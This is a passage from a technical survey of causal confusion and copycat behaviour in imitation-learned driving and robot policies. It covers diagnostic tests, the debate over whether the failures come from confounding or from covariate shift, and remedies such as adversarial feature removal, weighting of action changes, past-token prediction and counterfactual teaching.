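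Their own method therefore lets policies act. It first trains a single network to imitate the expert from every possible subset of the inputs. Let X be the list of n inputs and G a list of n zeros and ones that marks which inputs the policy may use. The policy for a given subset is

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and so sets the excluded inputs to zero. The network f also receives G, which lets it distinguish an excluded input from one that happens to be zero. During training, each example comes with a randomly drawn G.

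The method then searches for the best subset of inputs. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, too many to try one by one. De Haan and colleagues assume that each input contributes separately to the score, so the search only has to estimate one weight per input. It draws a subset, runs the policy for that subset through an episode, records the total reward, and fits the weights to all the results so far by linear regression. Later draws are more likely to include inputs with high weights. On MountainCar and Hopper, this search found the right inputs and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy trained on the unmarked screen.

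If reward can't be measured, the subsets can be scored with the expert's answers instead. The search runs a mixture of the policies and selects the situations where they disagree most. The expert says what to do in those situations, and each subset's score is how well its policy agrees with the answers. On MountainCar and Hopper, a small number of questions recovered part of the lost reward. DAgger, in which the expert repeatedly labels situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do as well. Questioning the expert did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is too rough a substitute for reward.

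The search also needs inputs that it can switch off separately. Single pixels are not useful units, so for the Atari games they first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. When they mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used questions to the expert. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* that the method did not scale to the driving images and simulated robots on which they wanted to compare it with their own.

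In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find misleading inputs by deliberately varying a system's starting state, without using rewards or asking an expert questions. Under their assumptions, the method never discards an input that the expert used. It also requires separable inputs, and they demonstrated it on two small control systems.

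### Cars that stop and benchmarks that miss it

A policy can copy its past actions without having a record of them. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, to act on one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The speed was enough to cause the problem, because a car that is standing still at one moment in the demonstrations is nearly always standing still at the next, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some cars stopped at a red light and never set off again.

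Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem and counted the failures it caused. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds when time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. They compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the policies trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not remove it.

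Codevilla and colleagues could count these failures because their cars drove in a simulator. Researchers gave many later driving policies only an open-loop test, usually on the nuScenes dataset. An open-loop test compares the path a policy plans with the path a human driver took, without letting the policy drive. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues gave a small network the car's past path and speed but no camera images. The network had about 20% less error than methods that used cameras.

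Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the car's past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it. Their network received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and navigation command. Its planned paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human's over three seconds, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two leading systems that used cameras as well as these inputs. Much of this result is due to the data, 73.9% of which is straight driving. Even a rule that continued straight ahead at the current speed averaged 0.83 metres from the human's path.

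Li and colleagues then altered VAD's inputs one at a time.

| Change to VAD's inputs | Average distance from the human's path (metres) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71% |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 | 3.08% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% |

With blank images, VAD could not detect any objects, but its planned paths hardly changed. This suggests a fault, because a planner should not produce almost the same path when it has no view of the road. VAD's strong response to speed is weaker evidence of a fault, because a slower car should plan a shorter path.

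Li and colleagues also measured how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. Their camera-free network did worse than UniAD, at 2.93% against 1.59%. But a plan to stand still scores very well on this measure, so it would not detect the inertia problem.

Driving researchers then began to test more widely. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) still defends open-loop tests as fast and useful if the test data and measures are suitable. It reports results with and without the car's own motion as an input, separates straight driving from turns, and adds closed-loop tests, in which the policy drives and its actions change what it sees next. It also cites a simulator study that tries to approximate closed-loop evaluation with an open-loop calculation.

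The driving systems in these experiments are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The question still matters because engineers continue to give policies their own past actions. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) gives a robot policy its actions from about the last second to compensate for slow image processing. In training, those actions come from the demonstrations, with a little random noise added to imitate the differences the policy will encounter in use.

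### Running the tests

Closed-loop rollouts come first, because only they can establish the failure that the other tests explain. The engineer trains the policy several times with the suspect inputs and several times without them, since training runs can differ by chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the random seed, and one crashed more often while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. The engineer should count crashes and unexplained stops separately, as in their 8-second rule, because a car that never moves has few collisions.

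If the expert is a program, the engineer can also compare the learner's action with the expert's at each step of the learner's run. This measures the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, which gives the better of the two bounds by Ross and colleagues. Wen and colleagues did this in CARLA, where the rule-based expert can produce an action even in situations that the demonstrations never reached.

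A policy can benefit from its history and still copy its own actions, so comparing rollouts with and without history can miss the fault. In Wen and colleagues' CARLA tests, a policy given one image and the car's speed completed 42.7% of its episodes, and adding earlier images reduced this to 33.0%. When they hid the speed, the policy with one image completed 9.2% and the policy with history 25.7%. History helped in this case because the policy needed it to infer the car's speed. But the policy was still copying to some extent, since a version trained with more weight on the moments when the expert changed its action completed 36.8%.

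The next test is to remove or scramble the history of a policy that is already trained. *MOON* (2026) describes a version for policies that follow spoken-style directions through a simulated building, in which each comparison starts from the same simulator state and either keeps or clears the policy's visual history. While the policies were on the right route, keeping the history raised their success rate by 27.7 percentage points. After they had left the route, it made recovery harder. Removing only the images from off the route undid a small part of this harm, so those images were not the main cause. An average over all states could have hidden the harm, and a test that used only states from the expert's route would have missed it.

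The policy could also fail after its history is cleared simply because it never saw such an input in training. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) includes a control for this, in a task where a robot has to remember a colour it saw earlier. The robot chose the wrong colour when the experimenters masked the frames showing the right one, but its choice stayed the same when they masked other frames. An engineer should hope for this result, because it shows that the policy uses the part of the history the task requires.

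The test may also show that the history hardly matters. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, tested three vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They replaced the internal representation of the previous frame with one from another episode and measured how much the action changed. In the smallest model, which they studied in most detail, the previous frame gained influence only when they blacked out the current frame completely. Partly covering or blurring it made no significant difference. They also found that the models stored almost nothing about the previous frame that was not already visible in the current one.

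These policies therefore show little sign of copying, but the test was limited because the models never acted on their predictions and the main one saw only two frames at a time. Liao and Cao also took a precaution that is useful for policies that choose actions partly at random. They replaced each history with itself, measured how much the action still changed, and subtracted that change from their results.

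An engineer can test whether a cloned policy repeats itself more than the expert does by measuring how well each one's past actions predict its next action. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the expert's next action from the expert's earlier actions alone. They then trained another such network on the cloned policy's own runs and compared the two networks' errors.

| | Error on the expert's runs (× 100) | Error on the cloned policy's runs (× 100) |
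|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 1.602 | 0.966 |
| CARLA with speed hidden | 1.602 | 0.741 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| HalfCheetah | 9.81 | 5.86 |
| Walker2d | 2.47 | 0.74 |

In every task, past actions predicted the next action better for the cloned policy than for the expert. This is only indirect evidence that the policy relies on its past actions, because a car that has crashed into a wall is also predictable. The engineer should therefore check whether the repetition began before or after the failure.

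The same small network can help locate the moments in the held-out demonstrations when the expert changes its action, for example when a light turns green, because its largest errors fall there. The engineer can then measure the cloned policy's error at those moments separately. Wen and colleagues' history policy did worse at these moments than the policy that saw a single image, and better everywhere else. Overall accuracy is a poor measure in such a task. If the expert changes its action in one frame out of 100, a policy that only copies the previous action is right 99% of the time, and training will select it over a sensible policy that disagrees with the expert in two frames out of 100.

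The last test is to change one input while holding the others fixed, as Li and colleagues did with speed. It works best when the engineer knows in advance how that change should affect the right action, and ideally it shouldn't affect it at all.

### A robot memory that works as a clock

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) applied this idea to robots that have to count. In one simulated task, the robot picks up a cube and puts it on a target as many times as instructed, up to five, and then presses a button. In the other, it swings a cube back and forth between two targets. The policy's memory consists of 32 time-stamped frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far.

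Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds. A pause does not change how many repetitions the robot has completed, so it should not affect when the robot presses the button. But successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 on the picking task and from 44 to 10 on the swinging task. In almost all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early. Rolling the wrist back and forth for the same time reduced successes as much. When the task required two or more repetitions, the robot never succeeded after pauses.

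The pauses might have disturbed the robot in some other way, so Zhang and An repeated them with the robot's clock stopped and the paused frames kept out of its memory. The robot stood still for just as long, but its success returned to within three episodes of the original level. They also changed the time stamps without pausing the robot. When the clock ran 1.5 times as fast, successes on the picking task fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. When it ran at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions.

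The policy learned this because the demonstrations proceed at a steady pace with almost no idle time. Elapsed time alone therefore predicts the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy on the picking task and 80% on the swinging task. This is causal confusion with time as the misleading input. The expert stopped because it had finished the repetitions, and a certain amount of time had usually passed by then.

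Removing the time stamps did not solve the problem. A policy trained without them still fell to 21 successes on the picking task and 14 on the swinging task when it paused. The paused frames still took up places in the memory, and the policy treated a fuller memory as more progress. An engineer who deletes a suspect input therefore has to rerun the test, because the policy may still get the same information from another input.

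How well other kinds of memory did depended on what they recorded. On the picking task, a policy that keeps only the changing parts of images fell from 39 successes to 21 with wrist movements, while a policy that keeps a written list of completed sub-goals went from 46 to 47. A policy with no memory stayed near its usual 18. The policy from *SimpleMemVLA* had passed its own masking test and lost little to pauses on this task, but it fell from 50 to 38 with wrist movements, so a policy that passes one test for misuse of history may still misuse it in another way.

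Adding pauses to the training data was not a good remedy. On the picking task, pauses no longer reduced the policy's success, but only because the policy had become worse at counting even when there were no pauses. A memory that collapsed each uneventful stretch into one frame worked better and required no retraining. It raised successes on the swinging task from 13 to 43 when the robot closed its gripper on empty air and returned. However, this memory used information from the simulator that a real robot would have to estimate, and it sometimes collapsed a real repetition as if it were uneventful.

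All of these experiments took place in simulation with scripted interruptions, so they do not show how often real robots fail this way. Two runs of the same condition could differ by up to 8 successes out of 50, and Zhang and An advise caution with differences below about 10. The main effects are much larger.

### The objection that nothing is hidden

De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder that links the current inputs to the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues blame covariate shift instead. They use a standard definition of confounding, under which a state s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s), and they find no such difference in these experiments.

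In the brake-light example, varied enough demonstrations would include some with the light on and a clear road, and others with the light off and a pedestrian present. The expert would brake for the pedestrian regardless of the light, so a capable policy would learn to ignore the light. When such demonstrations are scarce, the policy's errors are concentrated in the situations that its own actions will make common.

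Spencer and colleagues also question the evidence. Plain behaviour cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. On Hopper, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, and on HalfCheetah 4,605 against 4,487. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', and report reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. They conclude that the standard tasks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers meet in practice.

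"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" sorts problems into three regimes based on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the demonstrations cover the situations the learner will reach. It uses this classification instead of a causal diagnosis.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover the learner's situations? | Limit on the extra cost of plain cloning | What Spencer and colleagues recommend |
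|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not a separate condition | Approaches zero as the error does | More data and a broad enough model |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least rarely | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | A simulator and the existing demonstrations |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε | Repeated questions to the expert |

T, u and ε mean the same as in the bounds by Ross and colleagues. C is the largest factor by which any situation can be more common for the learner than for the expert. If the learner gets stuck at green lights 20 times as often as the expert, C is at least 20. For the policy that errs once in a thousand decisions, with runs of 100 decisions, u = 1 and C = 20, the extra cost is at most 2, compared with 10 under the T² bound. If C is 100 or more, the new bound is no better than the T² bound. ALICE, Spencer and colleagues' method for the middle regime, is designed to remove the dependence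 on C by adjusting for the shift.

The prize-or-frog problem belongs in the hard regime, because the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and the records never contain a frog.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that in one case no amount of data would help. They leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to correct its actions. The training data come from moments when a human operator takes over, and the target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action out. They prove that the training problem is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch.

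This is a useful warning, but it does not refute Spencer and colleagues. Cloning the operator from scratch would work with unlimited data and a capable network. It fails here because, as Guo and colleagues say, a small network cannot learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers. Their method leaves the large model's action out of the small network's inputs. With two hours of human data, the full method raised the success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10.0% for the large model alone to 53.3%. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from leaving out that input.

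In practice, the dispute mostly affects which remedy to try first. On Spencer and colleagues' view, an engineer who finds copycat behaviour should first train a larger model, optimise it better and collect more varied data, then check whether the gap between prediction and performance closes. The variety of the data matters more than the amount, since Codevilla and colleagues found that adding hours of training data made the inertia problem worse. They attribute this to the data's diversity growing too slowly.

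De Haan and colleagues' view suggests finding the misleading input and removing it. This works for a brake light, which the expert never needed. It works less well for speed, which drivers use but which also reveals the previous action. Without speed as an input, Wen and colleagues' single-image policy fell from 42.7% to 9.2%. A search that can only keep or discard each input can't handle such a case well, so the engineer has to change how the policy learns to use the input.

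Neither remedy will help if self-delusion causes the repetition, and the tests for copying cannot by themselves distinguish the two faults. If the expert's hidden information is available in a simulator or old records, the engineer can add it to the learner's inputs and retrain. If the policy still repeats itself with all the information the expert had, self-delusion is not the cause.

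## Remedies that use only recorded demonstrations

The simplest remedy for copycat behaviour is to remove the history, so that the policy acts only on the current observation. This does little harm if that observation contains nearly everything the task requires. In Wen and colleagues' driving tests, a single image was enough as long as the policy also received the car's speed. They suggest that speed was the main information missing from the image, because most of the demonstrations came from light traffic.

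Leaving out history hurts performance much more when a robot has to remember something. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave real robots tasks such as searching six drawers for a key. Policies without history opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. In another task, they signalled that they had finished after moving one handful of marshmallows instead of two. Their success rate averaged 14.4% over four tasks.

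A policy with too little history may also move erratically. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained a simulated robot to carry a brick to the centre of a table, withdraw its arm, and then return the brick to its starting place. Policies given only the last four frames could not distinguish the stages of the task, because grasping the brick looks the same in both directions. They switched between plans, and the resulting jerky movements led to collisions and failed grasps.

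Most remedies therefore keep the history and change how the policy learns from it.

### Hiding the previous action

Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale used an early version of this idea in their driving policy ChauffeurNet. During training, they removed the record of the car's past motion at random. Because the record was sometimes missing, the policy also had to learn to drive from the scene.

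In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested random removal on six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but not velocities. On five of the six, it scored lower than plain cloning from two successive observations. They explain that the misleading information in ChauffeurNet was in a single input, whereas their policies could infer the previous action from many inputs together.

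One method removes information about the previous action from the policy's internal features. An encoder network turns the observations into features, and a decoder predicts the next action from them. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the same features. Training adjusts the encoder to make the decoder's predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate.

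If the encoder removed every trace of the previous action, the decoder would do badly, because the next action usually resembles the previous one. The method therefore also gives the adversary the true next action. The adversary can guess much of the previous action from that alone, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding what the two actions share. It learns to remove only the excess. The full objective is

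L(F(eₜ), aₜ) + λ KL(eₜ) − α L(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

The encoder and the decoder F minimise this quantity, while the adversary D maximises it. L is the squared prediction error, and eₜ is a noisy sample of the features around their mean μₜ. The middle term penalises the encoder for each bit of information it passes on, and λ and α set the strength of the two penalties.

| Average reward | One observation | Two observations | Random removal | Adversarial method | Expert |
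|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The gains were large on Hopper and Walker2d but small on Humanoid, where every cloned policy fell far short of the expert. On Hopper, the adversary without the middle term raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though its error on held-out demonstrations was about ten times that of plain cloning.

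The adversarial method did not carry over well to camera images. The 2020 paper reported no significant improvement there, and later tests had similar results. On HalfCheetah with only images as input, the method scored 270, while plain cloning with history scored 615. Seo, Hwang, Yang and Kim (2023) kept the aim but replaced the adversary with a direct penalty on past-action information that leaks into the features. *HAMLET* (Koo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that both methods relied on simple networks, which limits how well they generalise.

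Other remedies change which parts of an image the policy uses. OREO (2021) hides whole objects at random during training, so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them, such as a brake light. GABRIL (2025) trains the policy to focus on the places where human demonstrators looked. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian looks at the pedestrian, so this should also weaken the influence of a dashboard light. Both remedies are better suited to misleading objects than to copied motion, which a policy can infer from how the whole scene shifts between frames. GABRIL also needs gaze recordings, which most existing datasets lack.

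### Learning from the moments when the expert changes its action

Instead of hiding the past action, an engineer can make copying it less rewarding. Wen and colleagues did this in 2021 with the small network described earlier, which predicts the expert's next action from past actions alone. They gave the moments with its largest errors more weight in the cloning loss:

Σₜ wₜ (π(observations up to t) − aₜ)²

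In one version, the weight wₜ is a fixed large number for the moments with the largest errors and 1 for all others. In the other, it grows exponentially with the error. In the earlier example, the copying policy made one error in 100 frames and the sensible policy made two. If the sensible policy's errors fall on frames with a weight of 1, its loss is 2. A weight of 5 on the expert's one change raises the copying policy's loss to 5, so training favors the sensible policy.

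When the policy was given the speed, the weighting raised the share of completed CARLA episodes from 33.0% to 43.4%, which only matched the policy without history. The weighting helped more when the speed was hidden. In that case it beat plain cloning both with and without history.

The success rate depends on which moments get more weight. Giving more weight to rare actions reduced it to 20.3%, and repeatedly raising the weight of whatever the policy got wrong reduced it to 3.0%. Putting too much weight on the changes also made some cars fail to stay in their lane. Wen and colleagues warn that the method could give high weights to wrongly recorded actions, because those are hard to predict too. On the earlier CARLA test for repetition, their policy scored 1.187, so it repeated itself less than plain cloning with history but still more than the expert.

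*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the policy into two networks. A memory network takes the whole history and learns to predict the change in action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The main network takes only the current image and the memory network's features, mₜ, and predicts the action itself. The main network's training signal does not update the memory network, so it cannot train those features to encode the previous action.

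They wanted features that help to predict the next action beyond what the previous action already tells. Information theory calls this quantity conditional mutual information, I, and defines it through uncertainty, H:

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

The equality holds because, once the previous action is known, the change and the next action determine each other. The inequality holds because having less information cannot reduce uncertainty. The data fix the first term on the right, so training can raise this lower bound only by making the change easier to predict from the features. Training therefore does not reward the memory network for storing the previous action, although some trace of it may remain.

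Chuang and colleagues compared the main remedies in the CARLA driving simulator, with the car's speed hidden from the policies. The cars drove 25 routes in four kinds of weather, and each policy that used history received six earlier images.

| Successful episodes | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 37.6 ± 6.1 | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| History, plain cloning | 67.1 ± 10.8 | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
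| Random removal of history | 70.1 ± 4.0 | 35.6 ± 3.5 |
| Adversarial removal | 58.0 ± 8.0 | 31.2 ± 5.2 |
| Extra weight on changes | 74.4 ± 7.3 | 41.9 ± 6.2 |
| Predicting the change | 78.1 ± 0.9 | 52.0 ± 2.3 |
| DAgger, 150,000 expert labels | 69.7 ± 8.4 | 42.7 ± 5.7 |

Predicting the change has a clear advantage in dense traffic, but in regular traffic its advantage is within the error margins of several other methods. DAgger's modest result is only weak evidence against asking the expert. In the 2020 tests, DAgger beat the adversarial method on all six simulated robots when it asked enough questions, scoring 2,170 against 1,296 on Walker2d.

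Chuang and colleagues also checked whether their policy copied less. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy would have kept it moving, and replaced every earlier image with the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The plain policy with history then stopped in 40.9% of cases, the weighted policy in 23.0% and theirs in 16.2%.

One control experiment trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which should have encouraged copying. The policy still completed 47.0 episodes in dense traffic, compared with 34.1 for plain history. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning the memory separately from the policy, whatever the memory learns to predict.

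All these results come from an earlier generation of policies. The driving networks were small, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods already scored higher on the same benchmark.

### Longer memories in current robot policies

Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that these policies can depend too little on their past actions, the opposite of copying. They applied the repetition test described earlier, with only the previous action as input. Older policies, which output a single best action, were more predictable than the expert, while diffusion policies with a long history were less predictable by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

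Past-token prediction trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken along with the future ones, so the policy must keep information about its past. To save computation, the method first trains the image encoder with a short history, freezes it, and stores its output for every frame. It then trains only the rest of the policy on long histories. On four real-world tasks that needed memory, the method succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

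Gains were smaller and less consistent in later tests. The original diffusion policy software already predicted past actions by default, so Agarwal and colleagues tested removing this prediction. They found that it clearly helped long-history policies on two tasks with the usual amount of data, but made little difference with half the data. Freezing the encoder accounted for part of the improvement, except on one task. Mark and colleagues, by contrast, found that freezing the encoder substantially harmed policies with plain history. The value of each part of the recipe therefore seems to depend on the task and the network.

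*HAMLET* adds memory to large robot models already trained on single frames. At each moment, the model compresses its current observation into a few learned summary tokens. A preliminary training stage makes the summaries of different moments distinct. A small transformer then takes the last four summaries and extracts what is useful for the next chunk of actions. Koo and colleagues tested this with Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 model.

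| Success rate | Current frame only | Earlier frames added | With *HAMLET* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three real tasks that need memory | 29.2% | 45.8% | 76.4% |
| LIBERO (simulated) | 95.6% | 86.8% | 97.6% |
| RoboCasa Kitchen (simulated, 100 demonstrations per task) | 62.6% | 59.3% | 65.4% |

Adding raw frames helped when the task required memory but hurt performance on the general benchmarks. *HAMLET* improved all three, but by only two or three percentage points in simulation. Joining the summaries without the transformer gave almost no gain on RoboCasa, so selecting from past information seems to matter more than having it available. Koo and colleagues suggest causal confusion as one reason raw frames hurt performance, but they did not test whether the policies were copying.

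BPP, short for Big Picture Policies, is more selective about the past, giving the policy only the current frame and a few key frames, such as the moment when a drawer came open. A person defines the key events for each task, and a general vision-language model checks for them about once a second. The model takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the policy receives no key frames from the last three seconds. BPP requires no further demonstrations, but it does use knowledge that the demonstrations do not supply.

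Mark and colleagues designed BPP around their explanation of why policies given long histories fail. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A robot that misses a marshmallow twice has a history unlike any in the data, even though its task has not changed. If the policy sees only the successful scoops, its input resembles the demonstrations.

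| Success rate on real robots | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 11.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Plain history | 0.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 31.8% |
| BPP | 33.3% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

BPP did best on every task, though its lead on the puzzle was small. It sometimes pressed the finish button too early because the vision-language model misclassified an empty-handed movement as a successful scoop. With enough demonstrations of the mug task, the policy that used plain history matched BPP, which supports the explanation that insufficient coverage was the problem.

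Agarwal and colleagues make a stronger case for plain history. They trained close to 200 policies and found that long histories did not generally cause collapse if the network was suitable and the data sufficient. Their best network looks up each past frame separately instead of receiving all frames as one long list. The design Torne and colleagues had used often failed with long histories, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism. In Agarwal and colleagues' version of the marshmallow task, plain history worked well with 92 frames and only 100 demonstrations. Their robot and setup differed from Mark and colleagues', so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

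With half the usual data, long-history policies still did worse on three of the five simulated tasks. Only one of those three required memory, and in it the robot had to push a block to the centre and back. Policies that managed the pushing usually returned the block to the right place, so the failures were mainly in learning to push. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the worse performance to overfitting, which then worsens covariate shift.

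Their remedy is to begin training with short histories and gradually add longer ones, so the policy learns the movements from inputs that are easier to cover. With half the data, this raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best plain long-history policy, depending on the task. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

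The length of the predicted chunk also matters. A policy that repeats one action can fit the next few steps but will fit a long sequence poorly. In a simulated task where a robot types a password, Mark and colleagues compared policies that predicted 10 and 50 future actions at a time. They trained a simple classifier to predict from each policy's features how many buttons the robot had pressed. When the policies controlled the robot, the classifier's error grew 7.2-fold with the shorter chunks and 2.9-fold with the longer ones. Predicting 50 actions and carrying out only the first 10 still worked much better than predicting 10.

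### Why one remedy suppresses past actions and another strengthens them

The adversarial method removes information about the previous action, while past-token prediction makes the policy keep it. Both can help because past actions contain two kinds of information. They show what the robot was just doing, which the policy can use as a shortcut when actions change slowly. They also show what the robot has already achieved, such as how many scoops it has delivered, which the current image may not reveal.

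The early remedies dealt with driving and walking, where policies needed to remember little beyond speed and recent motion, and the shortcut was the main danger. Newer tasks depend on events from many seconds earlier, and a policy that discards its past actions may be unable to track which step of the task it has reached.

The two methods also intervene at different points. Past-token prediction requires the policy to output past actions, but the loss does not reward it for repeating them as future actions. The adversarial method keeps whatever the previous action has in common with the next. Torne and colleagues' measurements suggest that both methods should aim for a policy that depends on past actions about as much as the expert does. Policies trained to predict all 16 past actions came close to that level.

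However, if a policy moves jerkily because it has learned the task badly, its actions will also be hard to predict from the previous ones. Low predictability on this measure may therefore be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Agarwal and colleagues found that the network design often failed, which makes this more plausible.

Mark and colleagues give a more useful rule: past-token prediction should help when past actions reveal what stage the task has reached. In the stacking puzzle, a policy can reconstruct its past movements only if it knows which pieces it has moved, and it needs the same knowledge to choose its next action. In the drawer search, the arm pulls back in the same way after finding an empty drawer and after a failed grasp. Past movements do not distinguish the two, and the method scored zero on this task. An engineer can check this before training by asking whether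 someone who saw only the recorded actions could tell how far the task had progressed.

### Objections about guarantees and transfer

Swamy and colleagues object that such remedies have no general guarantee, because the records contain only situations the expert reached. Training in situations the learner reaches has stronger guarantees.

In the password task, Mark and colleagues trained the policy's encoder to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which the policy needed to remember. The predictions became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but when the policy acted, their accuracy fell to 18%, compared with 86% without the extra training. The policy's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

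An engineer who cannot run the policy would not have noticed this. They would also have trouble choosing settings, such as how much weight to give to changes in action. Agarwal and colleagues ran every saved version of each policy in the simulator and reported the best, so their figures benefit from tests that such an engineer could not run.

Guo and colleagues add that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. Their examples include policies that bind their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The results above support a narrower transfer. Giving extra weight to changes and predicting the change both helped in driving and on simulated robots, and *HAMLET* also improved a second robot model, from 52.1% to 63.5%. But these tests all concern the use of history, so they give no reason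 to expect that a remedy for copied actions would also help a policy that ignores its instructions.

Guo and colleagues' other argument is that copying can be the exact optimum of the training loss. It applies to the small correcting network described earlier. Write h for the operator's action, b for the large model's and Δ for the correction, whose target is h − b. The training error is

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

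If the correcting network receives the large model's action b, it can learn to predict the operator's action h by itself and then subtract b. Suppose the large model would move the gripper 10 millimetres and the operator moves it 12. The correction should be 2 millimetres, and the network can produce it by predicting 12 and subtracting the 10 it was given. More data does not remove this solution, because it fits every example perfectly.

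Guo and colleagues point out that the proof does not cover ordinary copycat behaviour, in which the previous action is an input that happens to predict the target but is not part of it. A policy that always repeats the previous action makes an error whenever the expert changes course, so a policy that responds to the traffic light can achieve a lower loss. Training favours copying only if it cannot find that better policy, or finds one whose other errors outweigh those that copying makes at the few moments of change. This is why data, network design and weighting can all help with ordinary copying, whereas Guo and colleagues had to remove an input.

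None of these remedies is designed for self-delusion, and some could make it worse. In the five-armed bandit, a learner must remember which arm it pulled to learn anything from the reward. If an adversary removed the past action from its features, the learner could no longer make full use of its feedback. Giving extra weight to unexpected actions would also backfire, because the expert leaves the best arm only by mistake, and training would emphasise those mistakes. Past-token prediction would keep the record of pulls but would not stop the learner from treating its own pulls as an expert's choices.

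## Remedies that query the expert or run the policy

With only recorded demonstrations, the learner trains on histories of the expert's choices. An engineer who can also query the expert, or run the learner in a simulator, can train it on histories of its own choices. The learner makes those choices without knowing the hidden variable, so training does not teach it to treat them as evidence about that variable.

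### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues proposed a training procedure called counterfactual teaching. It needs a set of practice tasks and an expert who can say what to do at any point in them. Each run begins with a random draw of the hidden variable θ, such as which arm of a bandit is best. The expert is told θ, but the learner is not. Each action then takes four steps:

1. The learner gives a probability to each action the expert might choose.
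2. The learner samples its own action from these probabilities and carries it out. This action enters the learner's history.
3. The expert, who has seen the same history and knows θ, names the action it would take now. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action.
4. The training program discards the expert's action, and the run continues from the learner's.

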